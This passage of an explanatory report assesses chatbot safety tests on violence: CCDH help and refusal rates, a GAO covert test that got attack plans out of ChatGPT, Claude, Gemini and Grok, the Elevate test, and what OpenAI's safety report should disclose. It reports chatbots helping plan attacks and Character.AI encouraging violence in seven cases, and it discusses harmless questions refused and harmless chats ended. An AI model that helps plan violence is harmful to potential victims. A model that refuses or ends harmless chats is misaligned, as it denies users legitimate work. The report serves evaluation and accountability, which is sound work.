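| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% |
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Replika | Each helped in more than half |
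| Character.AI | Helped in more than half, and encouraged violence in seven cases |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half |
| Claude | Refused in 68% and discouraged violence in 76% |

Each chatbot gave about 70 responses, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and probably more because many of the responses came from the same scenarios. That is enough data to distinguish Claude from Perplexity, but not to rank chatbots with similar results. Refusing and discouraging are also different things, since at least 8% of Claude's responses discouraged violence without refusing to help.

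beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, which reprints CCDH's own summary, has a slightly vaguer version of the main finding: eight in 10 chatbots were "regularly willing" to help. The summary also mentions the Tumbler Ridge attacker's banned account. CCDH was campaigning for stricter safeguards as well as measuring the existing ones, so it matters exactly what it counted as help. A street address that anyone can find on a map and detailed advice about a weapon could both count, although one is far more dangerous than the other.

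The result suggests that ChatGPT failed to follow existing rules. OpenAI already prohibited help with planning violence, and these users had given ChatGPT reasons for concern before asking for information. The October rule that ChatGPT should answer more cautiously after warning signs addresses the same situation. The teen limits would also cover the questions about weapons, because the researchers used accounts for 13-year-olds.

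But the results are a year old, and OpenAI has since introduced age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens. Repeating the 18 scenarios would show whether ChatGPT has improved. To find out what the teen limits add, researchers would also have to ask only the weapons questions, from a teenager's account with no earlier talk of violence. They would need to check that the new limits were active on that account, because in its October announcement, as Constantin reported it, OpenAI promised only that the rollout would start within a few weeks.

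The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and spending for the US Congress, also got past chatbots' safeguards. It covertly tested common AI platforms and used them to create viable attack plans, according to its report *Artificial Intelligence*. The platforms were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). GAO released the report on 18 November, but it is dated 16 October, two weeks before OpenAI announced the new limits. Claude's inclusion is consistent with its good result in the CCDH test, because a chatbot that refuses two requests in three can still help someone who keeps trying.

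### Tests of whether a chatbot encourages violence

A chatbot can refuse to help with an attack and still make someone angrier. The Christchurch Call Foundation, set up after the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand, developed a test called Elevate to measure that risk in 11 chatbots. Mackenzie Rice, who advises the foundation, described it to Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*

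In some of Elevate's scenarios, users look for information about extremist ideas, and the chatbot should recognise when to hold some of it back. In others, users talk about their grievances, and the chatbot should avoid making those users more extreme. It fails a scenario if most of the human judges think it handled the conversation badly. The foundation didn't require a unanimous verdict, because people disagree about when venting becomes a real risk.

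OpenAI will face the same disagreement when ChatGPT starts ending chats because a user seems to be fixating on violence. If trained judges can't agree on a conversation, some of them will think the software's decision is wrong. It would help to know how often judges disagree with each other, as well as how often the software's decisions differ from the majority view.

Staged conversations may also make chatbots look better or worse than they are in ordinary use. Testers often state their intentions early and clearly, while a real user may reveal theirs over months.

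### What the Community Safety Report would have to contain

Outsiders can check what ChatGPT says by asking it questions, but they depend on OpenAI to learn how many real chats ChatGPT ends, how many users the company reports to the police and how those cases turn out. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months.

OpenAI says the report will explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other safety problems. It also promises anonymised examples, changes to its policies and "relevant data to support these findings". But OpenAI didn't say which figures it will publish. It promised "meaningful findings", which, as Rijo points out, lets the company decide what counts as meaningful.

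The examples could help people understand how OpenAI makes decisions, especially if they include its mistakes. But they can't show how often OpenAI makes mistakes, because it will choose which cases to describe. The table lists six figures that would help show how common mistakes are, and what each figure would leave out if OpenAI published only a total.

| Missing figure | What it would help to show | What a total would leave out |
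|---|---|---|
| Referrals by outcome | How often police found a real danger | Cases still open, and differences between countries |
| Chats ended | How many people the rule affects | How many of those chats were harmless |
| Appeals upheld | How often OpenAI accepts that it made a mistake | People who never appealed |
| Adults placed in the teen version | What age prediction costs adults | Adults who never verified their age |
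| Minors missed | How many teenagers escape the teen limits | Whether they are 13 or 17 |
| Harmless questions refused | What pupils, historians and others lose | Whether ChatGPT followed its policy or misapplied it |

The total number of upheld appeals can mislead. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly ends 10,000 chats, 100 of those users appeal, and OpenAI upholds 90 of the appeals. OpenAI could truthfully report 90 upheld appeals despite 10,000 mistakes. Having trained reviewers read a random sample of ended chats would be better. If they judged 400 out of 1,000 to be harmless, the share of all ended chats that were harmless would probably be between 37% and 43%.

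Finding dangerous chats that the software missed is much harder. If one user in a million is planning an attack, a random sample of 10,000 users will almost certainly contain none of them. OpenAI would have to sample mostly from chats that scored just below the threshold for flagging, then adjust its estimate to account for that selection. It could also check whether people later charged with violent crimes had used ChatGPT and, if so, whether its systems had flagged them.

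OpenAI could write a fixed set of harmless questions about history, news, hunting and home security, and ask each one from adult and teenage accounts. It should also repeat the questions about past attacks, changing the stated reason for asking. If the all-user limits work as described, someone who claims to be a historian should get the same level of detail as someone who gives no reason.

The first report covers six months, only the last two of which come after the October announcement. Monthly figures would let readers compare the periods before and after it, which a single six-month total would not. OpenAI would also need to give the date each limit took effect.

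Someone outside OpenAI would still need to check the figures. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Meetali Jain, the executive director of Tech Justice Law, argued that nobody could hold OpenAI to its promises if it policed itself (So (2026), in *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). The Youth AI Safety Institute asked OpenAI to give independent researchers access before and after product releases, along with data and the results of its own safety tests.

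Researchers especially need access from OpenAI to test the limits on violence, because posing as an attacker on an ordinary account could get them banned or even reported to the police. OpenAI could give approved researchers accounts that its reviewers know are tests but that its software treats like any other. The researchers could then check when ChatGPT ends a chat and whether a parent gets an alert, without prompting a police report about a fictional attacker.
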